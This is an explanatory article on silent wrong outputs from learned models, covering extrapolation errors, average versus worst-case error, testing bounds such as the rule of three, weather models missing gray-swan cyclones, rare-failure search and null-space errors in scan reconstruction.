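# Silent wrong outputs from approximate computation in learned models

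## What is a silent wrong output?

A silent wrong output is a result from a computer program that is further from the correct value than its users can accept and that comes with no sign of trouble, such as a crash, error message, warning or low confidence score. Any software can produce such outputs, but they are a particular problem for learned models, which are programs whose parameters (adjustable numbers) are set by a training procedure so that the program reproduces a collection of examples. Learned models read medical scans, detect pedestrians for cars and write text and code. Their builders do not write a rule for each input, so a wrong output often breaks no rule that could trigger an error message. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) describe the problem as confident wrong outputs "with no explicit crash, exception, or error code".

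The target function is the function whose values people want. For a model that reads scans, the target function assigns each scan its true diagnosis. The model computes some other function, which approximates the target if the two agree, or nearly agree, on the inputs that matter.

### A network fitted to a table of squares

Suppose a small neural network learns the function x² from a table of its values for x between −3 and 3. Each unit in the network multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant and, in the common ReLU design, replaces any negative result with zero. A sum of such units is always a chain of straight segments, so the network can only approximate the curve with short straight lines. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Exactness at Inference* with networks of twelve units. The error inside the range was 0.399 with five examples and 0.052 with 150.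 The extra examples added hardly any segments and mostly improved the placement of the bends between them.

If a user can accept errors of up to 0.5, called the tolerance, this is a good model between −3 and 3. Beyond x = 3 there are no examples, and the last straight segment continues. If its slope is about 6, which is the slope of the parabola at that point, the output follows the line 6x − 9. The gap between the target and the line is then x² − 6x + 9, or (x − 3)². It passes 0.5 at about x = 3.7, and at x = 6 the network returns 27 where the right value is 36. Past 3.7 the network still does the same multiplications and additions, and nothing about the number it returns shows that the error is now above the tolerance.

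Using smoother units does not fix this. Rocha and colleagues also trained a network of 64 GELU units, a type common in language models. At x = 200, it returned about 1,100 instead of the correct square, 40,000.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the outputs of two-layer ReLU networks approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. The proof assumes very wide networks and an idealised form of training, but in their experiments with other depths and widths, the outputs straightened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. They also proved that if the target is itself linear and the examples cover every direction, the network is correct arbitrarily far out. Whether an output outside the training range is wrong therefore depends on whether the target continues the way the network does, which cannot be determined from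 the training examples.

Other networks fail less visibly. Rocha and colleagues cite earlier work in which the outputs of networks with many input variables drifted towards a constant when the inputs were unfamiliar. That constant was close to the best single guess for the training data. They consider this in some respects more dangerous than an extreme output, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value.

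### Why some value always comes back

A function is computable if some program halts on every input with the right value, or with a value as close to it as requested. The function that the fitted network itself computes is computable because the network is a finite list of arithmetic steps, so it halts and returns a number for any input of ordinary size.

This is much weaker than it sounds. The square function is computable, but so is the function that returns 7 for every input. A program is right only if the function it computes matches the function somebody wants, and computability doesn't guarantee that match. The network computes its own function without fault at x = 6.

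The universal approximation theorem states that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network approximates it as closely as desired. Rocha and colleagues stress that the theorem guarantees nothing outside that region. It also guarantees only that such a network exists, and training may not find it. When Rocha and colleagues fitted networks of various widths to x², each network's maximum error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times that of the best possible chain with the same number of segments.

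Engineers knew a version of this problem before learned models were common. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues say a system can fail even when it meets its specification, if the specification did not adequately describe the system's purpose. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues applied the idea to learned systems, defining their unintentional failures as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Examples largely serve as a learned model's specification, and a table of examples that stops at 3 does not specify the value at 6.

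### The definition

Reliability engineers distinguish an error from a failure. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one, and a failure as the event in which that discrepancy passes stated limits. These limits, called the tolerance, depend on how the output is used. An error of 9 may not matter in a rough sketch of a curve but may matter a great deal in a braking distance. When the output is a label, such as "benign" or "malignant", there is usually no tolerance because the label is either right or wrong. For free text, someone has to judge whether the output is a failure, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

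An alarm is any signal that an output may be wrong, whether an error code, a warning, a low confidence score or a wide interval around an estimate. Write f for the function that the model computes, g for the target and ε for the tolerance. The output for input x is a silent wrong output if

|f(x) − g(x)| > ε and no alarm accompanies f(x).

Both conditions must hold at once. *Predicting silent failures of learned inference under restricted access* (Gianni, 2026) uses a definition of this form for systems that reconstruct the inside of an object from X-ray measurements. Such a system fails silently if the true value lies outside the reported interval and no check that can run without the true value detects a problem. A system that reports a very wide interval is not failing silently, because the width shows its uncertainty.

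Whether a wrong output is silent depends on both the model and the method used to flag its errors. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, describe a classifier that mislabelled an image from a clinical centre absent from its training data. One method of scoring confidence gave the prediction a low score, which caught the mistake, but another gave it a high score, which made the mistake a silent failure.

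Nobody can apply this definition while using the model, because checking an output requires g(x), and anyone who had g(x) would not need the model. People can count silent wrong outputs only in tests with known answers, or later, when they learn the correct answers.

Some writers use the term more broadly. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in a working system of language-model agents, counts every case in which an error signal existed somewhere but never reached a person in a usable form. It found at least 28 such cases. Many of them are failures to deliver an alarm, which need a different repair from failures to raise one.

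### The four outcomes in numbers

An output is right or wrong, and an alarm does or does not accompany it, which makes four outcomes. Suppose people use a model 1,000,000 times and 1,000 of the outputs are wrong. The alarm catches 90% of the wrong outputs and also goes off, mistakenly, on 1% of the right ones. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.)

| | No alarm | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
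| Output right | 989,010 | 9,990 (false alarms) | 999,000 |
| Output wrong | **100 (silent wrong outputs)** | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 989,110 | 10,890 | 1,000,000 |

The number of silent wrong outputs is the number of uses times the error rate times the alarm's miss rate. If a model is used 1,000,000 times with an error rate of 0.1%, and the alarm misses 10% of the errors, there are 100 silent wrong outputs. A model with ten times as many errors and an alarm that misses only 1% of them also produces 100. A model with half the first model's errors and an alarm that misses 30% of them produces 150. So a more accurate model can produce more silent wrong outputs than the one it replaces.

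The same arithmetic is standard for safety hardware. In the international standard IEC 61508, diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. According to a glossary from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is the total rate of dangerous failures times one minus the diagnostic coverage.

False alarms matter too, because an alarm that always rings leaves no silent wrong outputs but is useless. In the table, only 900 of 10,890 alarms are real, about one in twelve, so users may well stop checking them. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) treats false alarms and missed detections as separate risks for a monitor that scores a language model's text step by step and raises an alarm when the score drops below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms.

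The example also assumes that the 90% is the share of these particular errors that the alarm catches, since an alarm can do well on one kind of error and badly on another. Gianni simulated scans in which no X-ray passed through a small disc inside the object. Changing the contents of the disc then alters none of the measurements, so it has no effect on how often the alarm goes off. If all 1,000 errors in the table were of this kind, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 10 of them and miss the other 990. It is also not safe to measure how often alarms fail to go off and how often intervals exclude the true value, then multiply the two rates as if they were independent. Gianni proved that this gives the exact risk in a correctly specified linear Gaussian model, averaged over the objects the model assumes, but warns that it does not hold for learned systems in general.

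Yang and Wang ran a pedestrian detector through 100 simulated driving scenes made difficult by rain, fog, glare and obstructions. The detector broke the safety requirement in 31 of them, with no internal indication of trouble. A separate monitor, which checked that nearby pedestrians stayed detected with high confidence, flagged 29 of these failures, leaving 2 silent. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes.

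That result is encouraging but shows less than it appears to. The monitor checked much the same requirement that defined a failure, so the high catch rate is partly a result of the test's design. In both missed cases, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule against that. The sample is also small. Yang and Wang put the upper end of a 95% interval for the false-alarm rate at 3.6%; the same calculation for the miss rate, with 2 misses in 31, gives an upper end of about 21%.

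### What the term leaves out

A silent wrong output is an output that has wrong content and comes with no warning, unlike a crash, which users can see because the output stops. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, it is an unsignaled content failure. It is different from a "silent failure", which in dependable computing means that a system delivers nothing at all. Similarly, a "fail-silent" system stops producing output when it breaks, often by design.

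Abstention means explicitly declining to answer. Astor, Hirschfeldt and Jockusch (2018), in *Dense Computability, Upper Cones, and Minimal Pairs*, represent it with a special output symbol, an empty square. They also distinguish errors of omission, where a computation never finishes, from errors of commission, where it returns an incorrect answer. A silent wrong output is an error of commission. An operator can turn alarms into abstentions by withholding every flagged output. In the table, this would lower the answer rate (the share of inputs that get an answer) to 98.9%, but the 100 silent wrong outputs would still go out.

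Many systems also give slightly different outputs when people run them twice on the same input. This is harmless if both outputs lie within the tolerance. If two numerical outputs differ by more than twice the tolerance, at least one of them must be wrong, so comparing runs can reveal some errors. But runs can also agree on a wrong output, as with the network fitted to squares, which returns 27 instead of 36 for x = 6 every time.

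A silent wrong output also differs from deception, which requires that a system produce a false output in order to mislead someone. A chain of straight segments does not do this. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. In the failures it describes, the model is not gaming its instructions but attempts the task in the ordinary way and reaches a wrong answer with no detectable anomaly along the way. The preprint also separates silence from hallucination, the usual word for fluent invented content, because a hallucination may or may not come with a warning signal. A deceptive output can also be both wrong and unflagged, and a user might see no difference, but it has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

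### Where the error comes from

Error can enter at several points between the target function and the output. Training may have produced a function that is close to the target on average but far from it on some inputs, as with the squares. The data may not contain the answer, as with the disc that no X-ray crosses, and then a better fit to the same data does not help. The machine may execute something other than the trained model. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) describes defective chips on which a program ends normally, with no error indication, but gives a different output from a fault-free run. By the paper's figures, the number of defective chips that pass factory tests and reach data centres is at least ten times the published industry targets. Finally, for some target functions, no program gives the right value on every input. Astor and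 colleagues study how often a program can be right in such cases and whether it can flag the inputs on which it is not.

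## How can a model pass its tests and still be badly wrong on some inputs?

People usually test a learned model by running it on a sample of inputs, comparing each output with the right answer and averaging the errors. A large error on a tiny share of inputs hardly changes that average, and the sample may not contain any of them. So a model can get an excellent score on a fair test and still produce silent wrong outputs.

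### Average error and uniform error

Let f again be the function that the model computes and g the target function. Suppose that the possible inputs fill a region of size 1, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, and that all of them are equally likely. Mathematicians condense the gap between f and g into one number in several ways:

- The L1 error is the average gap, ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx.
- The L2 error is the square root of the average squared gap, √(∫ |f(x) − g(x)|² dx). Squaring gives large gaps more weight.
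- The uniform error, or worst-case error, is the largest gap anywhere in the region, sup |f(x) − g(x)|.

L1 and L2 are both kinds of average error. If some inputs are more likely than others, each gap counts in proportion to the probability density p(x) of its input, and the L1 error becomes ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| p(x) dx.

Now take a model that is exactly right except on one millionth of the region, where it is off by 1. Its L1 error is 1 × 0.000001, its L2 error is the square root of that, and its uniform error is 1. Compare it with a model that is off by 0.000001 everywhere:

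| | L1 error | L2 error | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by 1 on one millionth of the inputs | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Off by 0.000001 on every input | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

The two models have the same L1 error, although one is harmless for almost any purpose and the other may not be.

A low average error limits how common bad outputs can be. If a share s of the inputs have gaps larger than the tolerance ε, they add at least s × ε to the L1 error, so s cannot exceed the L1 error divided by ε. With an L1 error of 0.0028 and a tolerance of 0.1, at most 2.8% of inputs can be out of tolerance, but you can't tell from the average which inputs those are.

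Random testing may also miss these errors. One random test avoids the first model's bad region with probability 0.999999, so 100,000 independent tests all avoid it with probability 0.999999^100,000, or about 0.905. Testers who ran 100,000 tests would therefore see no failures about 90% of the time, and would report an error of zero.

### What a clean test record proves

A perfect record still rules out high failure rates. Suppose a model fails on a share p of its inputs and testers draw n inputs independently. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which a clean record becomes a 5% fluke, set

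(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the tests would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This is the rule of three: n tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. (Putting 2.5% in place of 5% gives the 3.6% limit that Yang and Wang reported after 100 scenes without a false alarm.)

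For the model above, 100,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound of 30 in a million on the failure rate, which is thirty times the true rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure.

Testing takes many more trials when a single failure would be catastrophic. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a car company that decides one at-fault accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should then release the car only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. Confirming that rate takes at least 100 million test miles, and by the rule of three it takes 300 million, all without an accident. Failure-rate targets in aviation are stricter than this.

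The rule also holds only if the tests are independent draws from the same inputs that users will supply and somebody notices every failure. These conditions are easy to break. Even when they hold, the rule bounds only how often the model fails, not how large its errors are. Ruling out a bad region completely takes formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set.

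### How many examples uniform accuracy needs

Training on enough examples might remove every region where the model is badly wrong. In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) worked out how many examples this would take.

In a small first demonstration, they trained a network on 1,000 randomly placed samples of a wavy function of one variable, log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). The L1 error was 0.0028 and the uniform error was 0.19, almost 70 times as large. The fit looks excellent on a plot of the whole curve, and the large errors are visible only when one zooms in.

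With one variable, more samples can fill the gaps. The trouble comes with many variables. Suppose the target is itself a ReLU network (the kind made of straight pieces) with d inputs, L layers and at most 3d units in each layer, and that no weight is larger than c. Someone wants a training method that gets within ε of any such target, everywhere, from m samples. Berner and colleagues proved that m must be at least

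(Ω / 32d)^d · (1/ε)^d,

where Ω equals c^L · (3d)^(L−1) / 48. For an accuracy of ε = 1/1024 this simplifies to

m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)).

For three layers and weights of up to 2, the formula gives a required sample count of 9,216 with two inputs, about 3 million with three and about 800 billion with five. The paper's own example, with 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of up to 2, requires about 10^160 samples, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. A network of that shape has only about 11,000 parameters, so anyone who knew the target function could store it in a small file.

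The proof uses a ReLU network that is zero everywhere except on one small cube, where it rises to a peak. With m samples of a function with d inputs, some cube with sides of roughly m^(−1/d) contains no samples. If the peak is in that cube, every sample is zero, just as it would be if the function were zero everywhere. A training method receives identical data in the two cases and returns the same model, which must be off by at least half the height of the peak in one of them. Halving the width of the empty cubes takes 2^d times as many samples, or 32,768 times as many with 15 inputs. Choosing sample points at random or based on earlier answers doesn't avoid this problem.

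Berner and colleagues also proved an upper bound of C^d · (1/ε)^d on the number of samples needed, where C depends on the size of the network and its weights. The method is crude. Bounded weights limit how steep the target can be, so it suffices to spread samples over the whole region and use each one to estimate the target's values nearby. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate as ε shrinks, but their constants differ greatly when d is large, and the authors suspect that neither bound is the best possible.

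A low average error requires far fewer samples. Standard results in learning theory show that the number needed for a given L2 error grows only polynomially with d. A narrow bump contributes almost nothing to an average, so a training method can miss it and still meet the target.

There are also classes of functions for which a practical number of samples can give accuracy on every input. If the target is a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m, then m samples determine it exactly. Similar results hold for polynomials in many variables with few terms, and for certain families of smooth functions called reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces. Someone who knows that the target is close to a polynomial could fit the polynomial first and then convert it into a network. But people usually lack this knowledge when they turn to deep learning, and the procedure hardly resembles how they train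 networks in practice.

The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that every training method does badly on at least one target. Real targets may be much easier to learn, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether bad behaviour is typical. Their experiments suggest that the problem can also arise in actual training. In 8,640 training runs, they trained networks on samples of other, randomly chosen networks with one or three inputs. The uniform error stayed clearly above the average errors, and with one input it seemed to level off as the number of samples increased. In a difficult case with 100 samples, the uniform error was about ten times the L1 error because the target had spikes that fell between the samples, much like the bumps in the proof.

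Keeping error low on every input also takes more storage than keeping it low on average. Zeighami and Shahabi (2024), in *Towards Establishing Guaranteed Error for Learned Database Operations*, studied models that predict where an item sits in a sorted list, and calculated how many bits a model needs to reach a given error on every possible list of n items. For a million items, each with about 4.3 billion possible values, and an allowed error of 50 positions, a model needs at least 185,000 bits to meet that limit in the worst case and at least 14 bits to meet it on average. The average-error figure may be too low by a factor of up to roughly the square root of n, which is 1,000 here, but that would raise it only to about 14,000 bits. If the items can be any real numbers, no finite model can bound the worst-case error for every list, because the items may be packed into an arbitrarily small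 interval.

### Why a good network can exist and training still miss it

The universal approximation theorem is a statement about uniform error, so it can sound like the guarantee that tests fail to give.

To prove the theorem, a mathematician picks the weights using complete knowledge of the target function, but a training procedure has only samples of it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on those samples, so two networks that agree on every sample score the same, even if one has a tall bump between samples and the other is flat there. In the setting of Berner and colleagues, the target is itself a small network, so a network with zero error exists, but no feasible number of samples is enough to identify it.

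Training can also be computationally hard. For some network designs, finding the weights that best fit the samples is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. The lower bound above doesn't depend on this difficulty, so a computer of unlimited speed would need just as many samples.

### When one input produces many outputs

Averages can also hide errors when a task has many parts. If a model produces 1,000 outputs for each job and each output independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, average accuracy is 99.9%, but about 63% of jobs contain at least one mistake. This matters when one mistake can ruin the job, as in a computer program.

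*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. It analyses a network layer that stores yes-or-no features in a list of numbers, with far fewer numbers than features. This arrangement, called superposition, is possible because only a few features are active at a time, but the features interfere slightly with each other. Each output unit handles one pair of features and should output yes only if both are active.

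In one simulation, there are about a trillion features, of which 1,024 are active, and one output for every pair of features, or about 6 × 10^23 outputs. The list has 273,387 numbers. On average, 427 outputs are wrong, a share of 7.1 × 10^−22. An evaluation that reported this share would give the layer a practically perfect score, even though at least one output is wrong on about 85% of the random draws.

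Nobody could build a layer of this size, so Li and colleagues simulated it by drawing only the few extreme values that decide whether any output is wrong. Their features also have random directions rather than learned ones, so the numbers don't describe any working model. The mathematics does establish how much the required length of the list depends on the measure of success. If k is the number of active features and m is the total, the share of wrong outputs approaches zero as long as the length grows faster than k, however many features there are. When m is very large compared with k, getting every output right on a typical input takes a length of about 8k · ln m with the simplest decision rule. Getting every output right on every possible input takes a length on the order of k² · ln m.

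### Distribution shift

So far we have assumed that the inputs in use are the same kind as the inputs in testing. When they differ, which is called distribution shift, a region of inputs that was negligible in testing can become important in use.

Suppose testers draw inputs with density p and users supply them with density q. The L1 error in testing is ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| p(x) dx, but the error in use is ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| q(x) dx. The earlier model, which is off by 1 on one millionth of the region, had a tested error of 0.000001. If 1% of users' inputs fall in that millionth, its error in use is 0.01, which is 10,000 times the tested figure, even though the tests were accurate for the inputs they covered.

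If no input is more than K times as likely in use as in testing, the average error in use is at most K times the average error in testing. This helps only if K is known. A bound on the uniform error is stronger because it holds for every choice of q within the region, and Berner and colleagues name distribution shift as one reason to want it. Attackers are another reason, since they can search for inputs on which the model fails and use only those. Even a uniform bound doesn't cover inputs outside the region, such as x above 3 for the network fitted to squares.

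### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Learned weather models are a good test case because researchers can control which storms the training data contains and compare the forecasts with what happened. These models learn from decades of reconstructed weather and now rival or beat the best physics-based simulations on average scores. Strong tropical cyclones do enormous damage but are rare in that record. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model had the same error everywhere, doubling it at those points would raise the global average error by only 0.5%.

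In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, a learned model that forecasts global weather in steps of several hours, on several versions of the data for 1979 to 2015. (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.) One version left out every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. A control version of the same size left out random samples but kept the strong storms. Two other versions left out strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five copies of the model on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose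 pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, with storms somewhat too weak |
| A quarter of the samples removed at random, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed worldwide | Pressure barely fell below 980 |
| Strong storms removed from one basin | In that basin, worse than with all the data, but pressure fell well below 970 for many storms |

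One such failure involved Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day in 2023. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts with each version of the model by combining its five trained copies with 51 slightly different starting conditions. With the full training data, almost all of the forecasts reached Category 5 strength, about a day late. Without strong storms in the training data, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, and in none did the central pressure fall below 980 hPa within five days. These forecasts all made the same mistake, so it did not show up as disagreement between runs, which forecasters often treat as a sign of uncertainty. The model predicted a moderate Category 3 storm while, as Sun and colleagues put it, "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate".

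The usual tests would not have exposed the problem. The model trained without strong storms scored about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. It also predicted the tracks of strong storms about as well, because a cyclone's path depends largely on broad winds, which are not rare. A physics check would not have singled it out either, because the models' forecasts violated the known balance between wind and pressure near a cyclone's centre whether or not their training data contained strong storms.

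The result for single basins is more encouraging, because a model trained without strong Pacific cyclones could use what it had learned from Atlantic ones. Strong storms outside the tropics, which were always in the training data, did not help, although their pressure is just as low. They form by a different mechanism and have different wind patterns. So whether a model has been trained on suitable examples depends on how the input variables combine, and checking that each one lies within its usual range is not enough.

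The finding covers one model, FourCastNet, and one kind of event, cyclones. Sun and colleagues only speculate that it carries over to others, and later results are mixed. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide around the city, the rain peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the training data for that area had never exceeded 33. Two models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast the event well, predicting peaks above 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but stayed below 33.

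The paper explains this result in the same way as the FourCastNet result, though the two may seem to conflict. The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere with as much rain or more, and the paper argues that the models transferred what they had learned from those. It found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. The case is less conclusive than the cyclone experiment because it relies on further training with altered data and an analysis of which regions influence a forecast. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms would have been very expensive, so it was not done. The models also did poorly on some extreme rain that was within the global range of the training data. The paper attributes this partly to the scarcity of such events and partly to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn broad patterns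 more easily than fine detail, which blurs sharp peaks. More examples would help with the scarcity but not necessarily with the blurring.

Newer models also produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Chalumeau and colleagues compared three of them with the leading physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones. The best one, FGN, predicted storm location better than the ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, which shows that skill on average weather can extend to cyclones. But FGN and another model, GenCast, tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference value. These models had strong cyclones in their training data, so the comparison does not test whether they can forecast a storm stronger than any they learned from.

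The same study shows how averages can hide such weaknesses. GenCast and a third model, FourCastNet 3, had nearly the same score over the whole globe, and GenCast was clearly better near cyclones. Yet for roughly the first six days, GenCast underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did, so even an average confined to cyclones missed the error that matters most to people in the storm's path. Averages can also hide rare errors in predicting a storm's track. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few storms that turned abruptly.

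The reference data may also be wrong. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which most of these models train, underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, so a model can match it perfectly and still underestimate them.

Learned models can avoid forecasting winds that are too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which its developers trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. They report that it forecasts intensity better than specialised regional simulations do, even though its input data is far coarser. Giving rare events more weight in training evidently helps with the kinds of storm already in the record, but this result doesn't show how such a model would handle a storm beyond the record.

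### Searching for rare failures

If random tests rarely include the inputs on which a model fails, testers can try to search for those inputs. Uesato and colleagues developed an early method for doing so in 2018, using two simulated tasks: driving a car without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid body on its feet. A typical humanoid controller fell about once in 110,000 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, random testing would need more than the roughly 300,000 runs used to train the controller.

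Their method trains a second network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely the controller is to fail. The finished controller fails too rarely for the predictor to learn from it, so the predictor learns from earlier versions, which failed more often during training. To find a failure, the testers draw many starting conditions, pick the one with the highest predicted risk, run the controller on it and repeat.

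A test set full of difficult cases exaggerates the failure rate, so the testers correct for this with importance sampling. If a certain kind of case appears 1,000 times as often in the tests as in ordinary use, each failure of that kind counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as every case that can fail has some chance of being selected.

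| Runs needed | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, driving (median) | 1,000 | 5 |
| To find one failure, humanoid (median) | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| To estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The estimates in the table count as successful if they fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

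These large savings depend on the earlier versions failing in ways that resemble the failures of the finished controller. If the finished controller has a new weakness, the predictor has no examples of it. The predictor may then assign a low risk to conditions that lead to failure, so the tests seldom include them and most estimates of the failure rate come out too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This keeps the method from doing much worse than random testing alone, but it doesn't help find failures that random testing would also miss.

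Li and colleagues found that an estimate can be badly off even when it seems precise. In one of their simulations, 4,096 random draws gave an average of 0.063 wrong outputs per draw, with a standard error of 0.011, but an exact formula put the true average at 0.327. Most of the true average came from rare draws on which a great many outputs failed together. The sample contained too few of these draws, which made both the estimate and its standard error too small. In a more extreme simulation, none of the 4,096 draws produced a wrong output, while the true average was about 3 × 10^19 wrong outputs per draw. The rule of three still held because draws with failures were rare, but those draws had enormous numbers of wrong outputs.

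They propose measuring near misses. On every draw, one can calculate the margin left before some output would have been wrong, then fit a curve to those margins and extend it to estimate how often the margin would reach zero. This works even when no test fails. In their model, the shape of the curve comes from theory, but for a trained network one would have to assume it. The method would also miss a bump between samples, because the error is zero right up to the bump's edge.

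Testers can also construct rare inputs. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from the real weather before Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Because a learned weather model is differentiable, they could calculate how a small change in the input alters the forecast. They used this to adjust the starting conditions step by step until the forecast storm turned west and struck the East Coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Small changes were enough, and the method also worked for four other hurricanes. It produces demanding test cases that no archive contains, but it doesn't show how likely they are. The forecast itself may be wrong, because it also comes from a learned model, and the FourCastNet experiment gives reason to doubt such models on storms beyond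 their training data. To check the forecast, somebody would have to run a trusted physics-based model from the same starting conditions.

These methods are harder to apply to language models. A simulator can reliably detect whether the humanoid fell, but a person or another model has to judge whether free text is wrong, and judges make mistakes. If one answer in a million is disastrous and the judge wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, then among a million answers the judge would flag about 1,000 harmless ones along with the disastrous one. Aiming the tests at likely failures improves that ratio, but people would still have to examine the flagged answers before they could estimate the rate of disastrous ones.

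## What does a model output when the data do not determine the answer?

FourCastNet had too few strong storms to learn from, and adding them improved its forecasts. In other tasks more examples help less, because the input lacks the information. For example, a medical scanner records signals that depend on the inside of a body, and a program works backwards from those signals to an image, which mathematicians call solving an inverse problem. If several bodies would have produced the same signals, the program still returns one image, and part of that image must come from something other than the signals.

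### Measurements and the null space

Write the unknown image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel. In many scanners the measurements y follow the rule

y = Ax + noise,

where A is a matrix (a table of numbers) that describes the machine. In computed tomography (CT), each row of A adds up the pixels that one X-ray crosses. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), each row picks out one spatial frequency, a pattern of stripes with a certain width and direction.

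If a CT image has only two pixels and one ray crosses both, a detector reading of 8 could come from 4 and 4, 1 and 7, or any other pair that adds up to 8. Raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the reading unchanged. The null space of A is the set of all such changes, that is, every δ for which Aδ = 0. A second ray through the first pixel alone would determine both values.

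Real scanners often leave a large null space because measuring takes time and, in CT, requires radiation. An MRI machine collects its frequencies line by line at a fixed rate, so a scan with fourfold acceleration collects about a quarter of the lines. With n pixels and m measurements, the null space has at least n − m independent directions. Gianni's simulated scans have 4,096 pixels and 2,891 rays, so the object could vary in at least 1,205 independent ways without changing any measurement.

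To choose among the images that fit, a program needs a prior, which is an assumption about what images usually look like. Older methods use a simple hand-written rule, for instance that an image consists mostly of flat patches. A learned prior comes from a network trained on earlier scans. In the two-pixel example, a network trained on smooth tissue would return 4 and 4, while one trained on images whose second pixel is usually three times the first would return 2 and 6. Both fit the measurement perfectly. When the patient resembles the training scans, the guess is usually good, which is how learned reconstruction produces sharp images from short scans. The guess is least reliable for an unusual feature, such as a rare lesion.

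### Why checks on the measurements miss these errors

Suppose the program expects the object x, but the patient is really x + δ, with δ in the null space.

1. The scanner records A(x + δ) + noise. Since Aδ = 0, this equals Ax + noise, which is what it would have recorded for x.
2. The program computes its image from those measurements, so it returns the same image for both patients, with the same interval around any estimate.
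3. Every check that runs without the true answer also starts from those measurements. One check might project the image back through A and compare it with y, another might compare reconstructions from different halves of the data, and a third might test whether the image resembles the training scans. Each gives the same result for both patients.

In the two-pixel case, the answer "4 and 4" matches the measurement exactly whether the true values are 4 and 4 or 1 and 7. If the program uses random numbers, its output can vary between runs, but the probabilities are the same for both sets of true values. An alarm therefore goes off for such errors only at its false-alarm rate. Making it more sensitive adds false alarms for healthy and unhealthy patients alike.

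If two realistic objects produce identical data, every reconstruction method must be wrong about at least one of them by at least half the distance between the two. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to estimate how large an error remains possible with any method.

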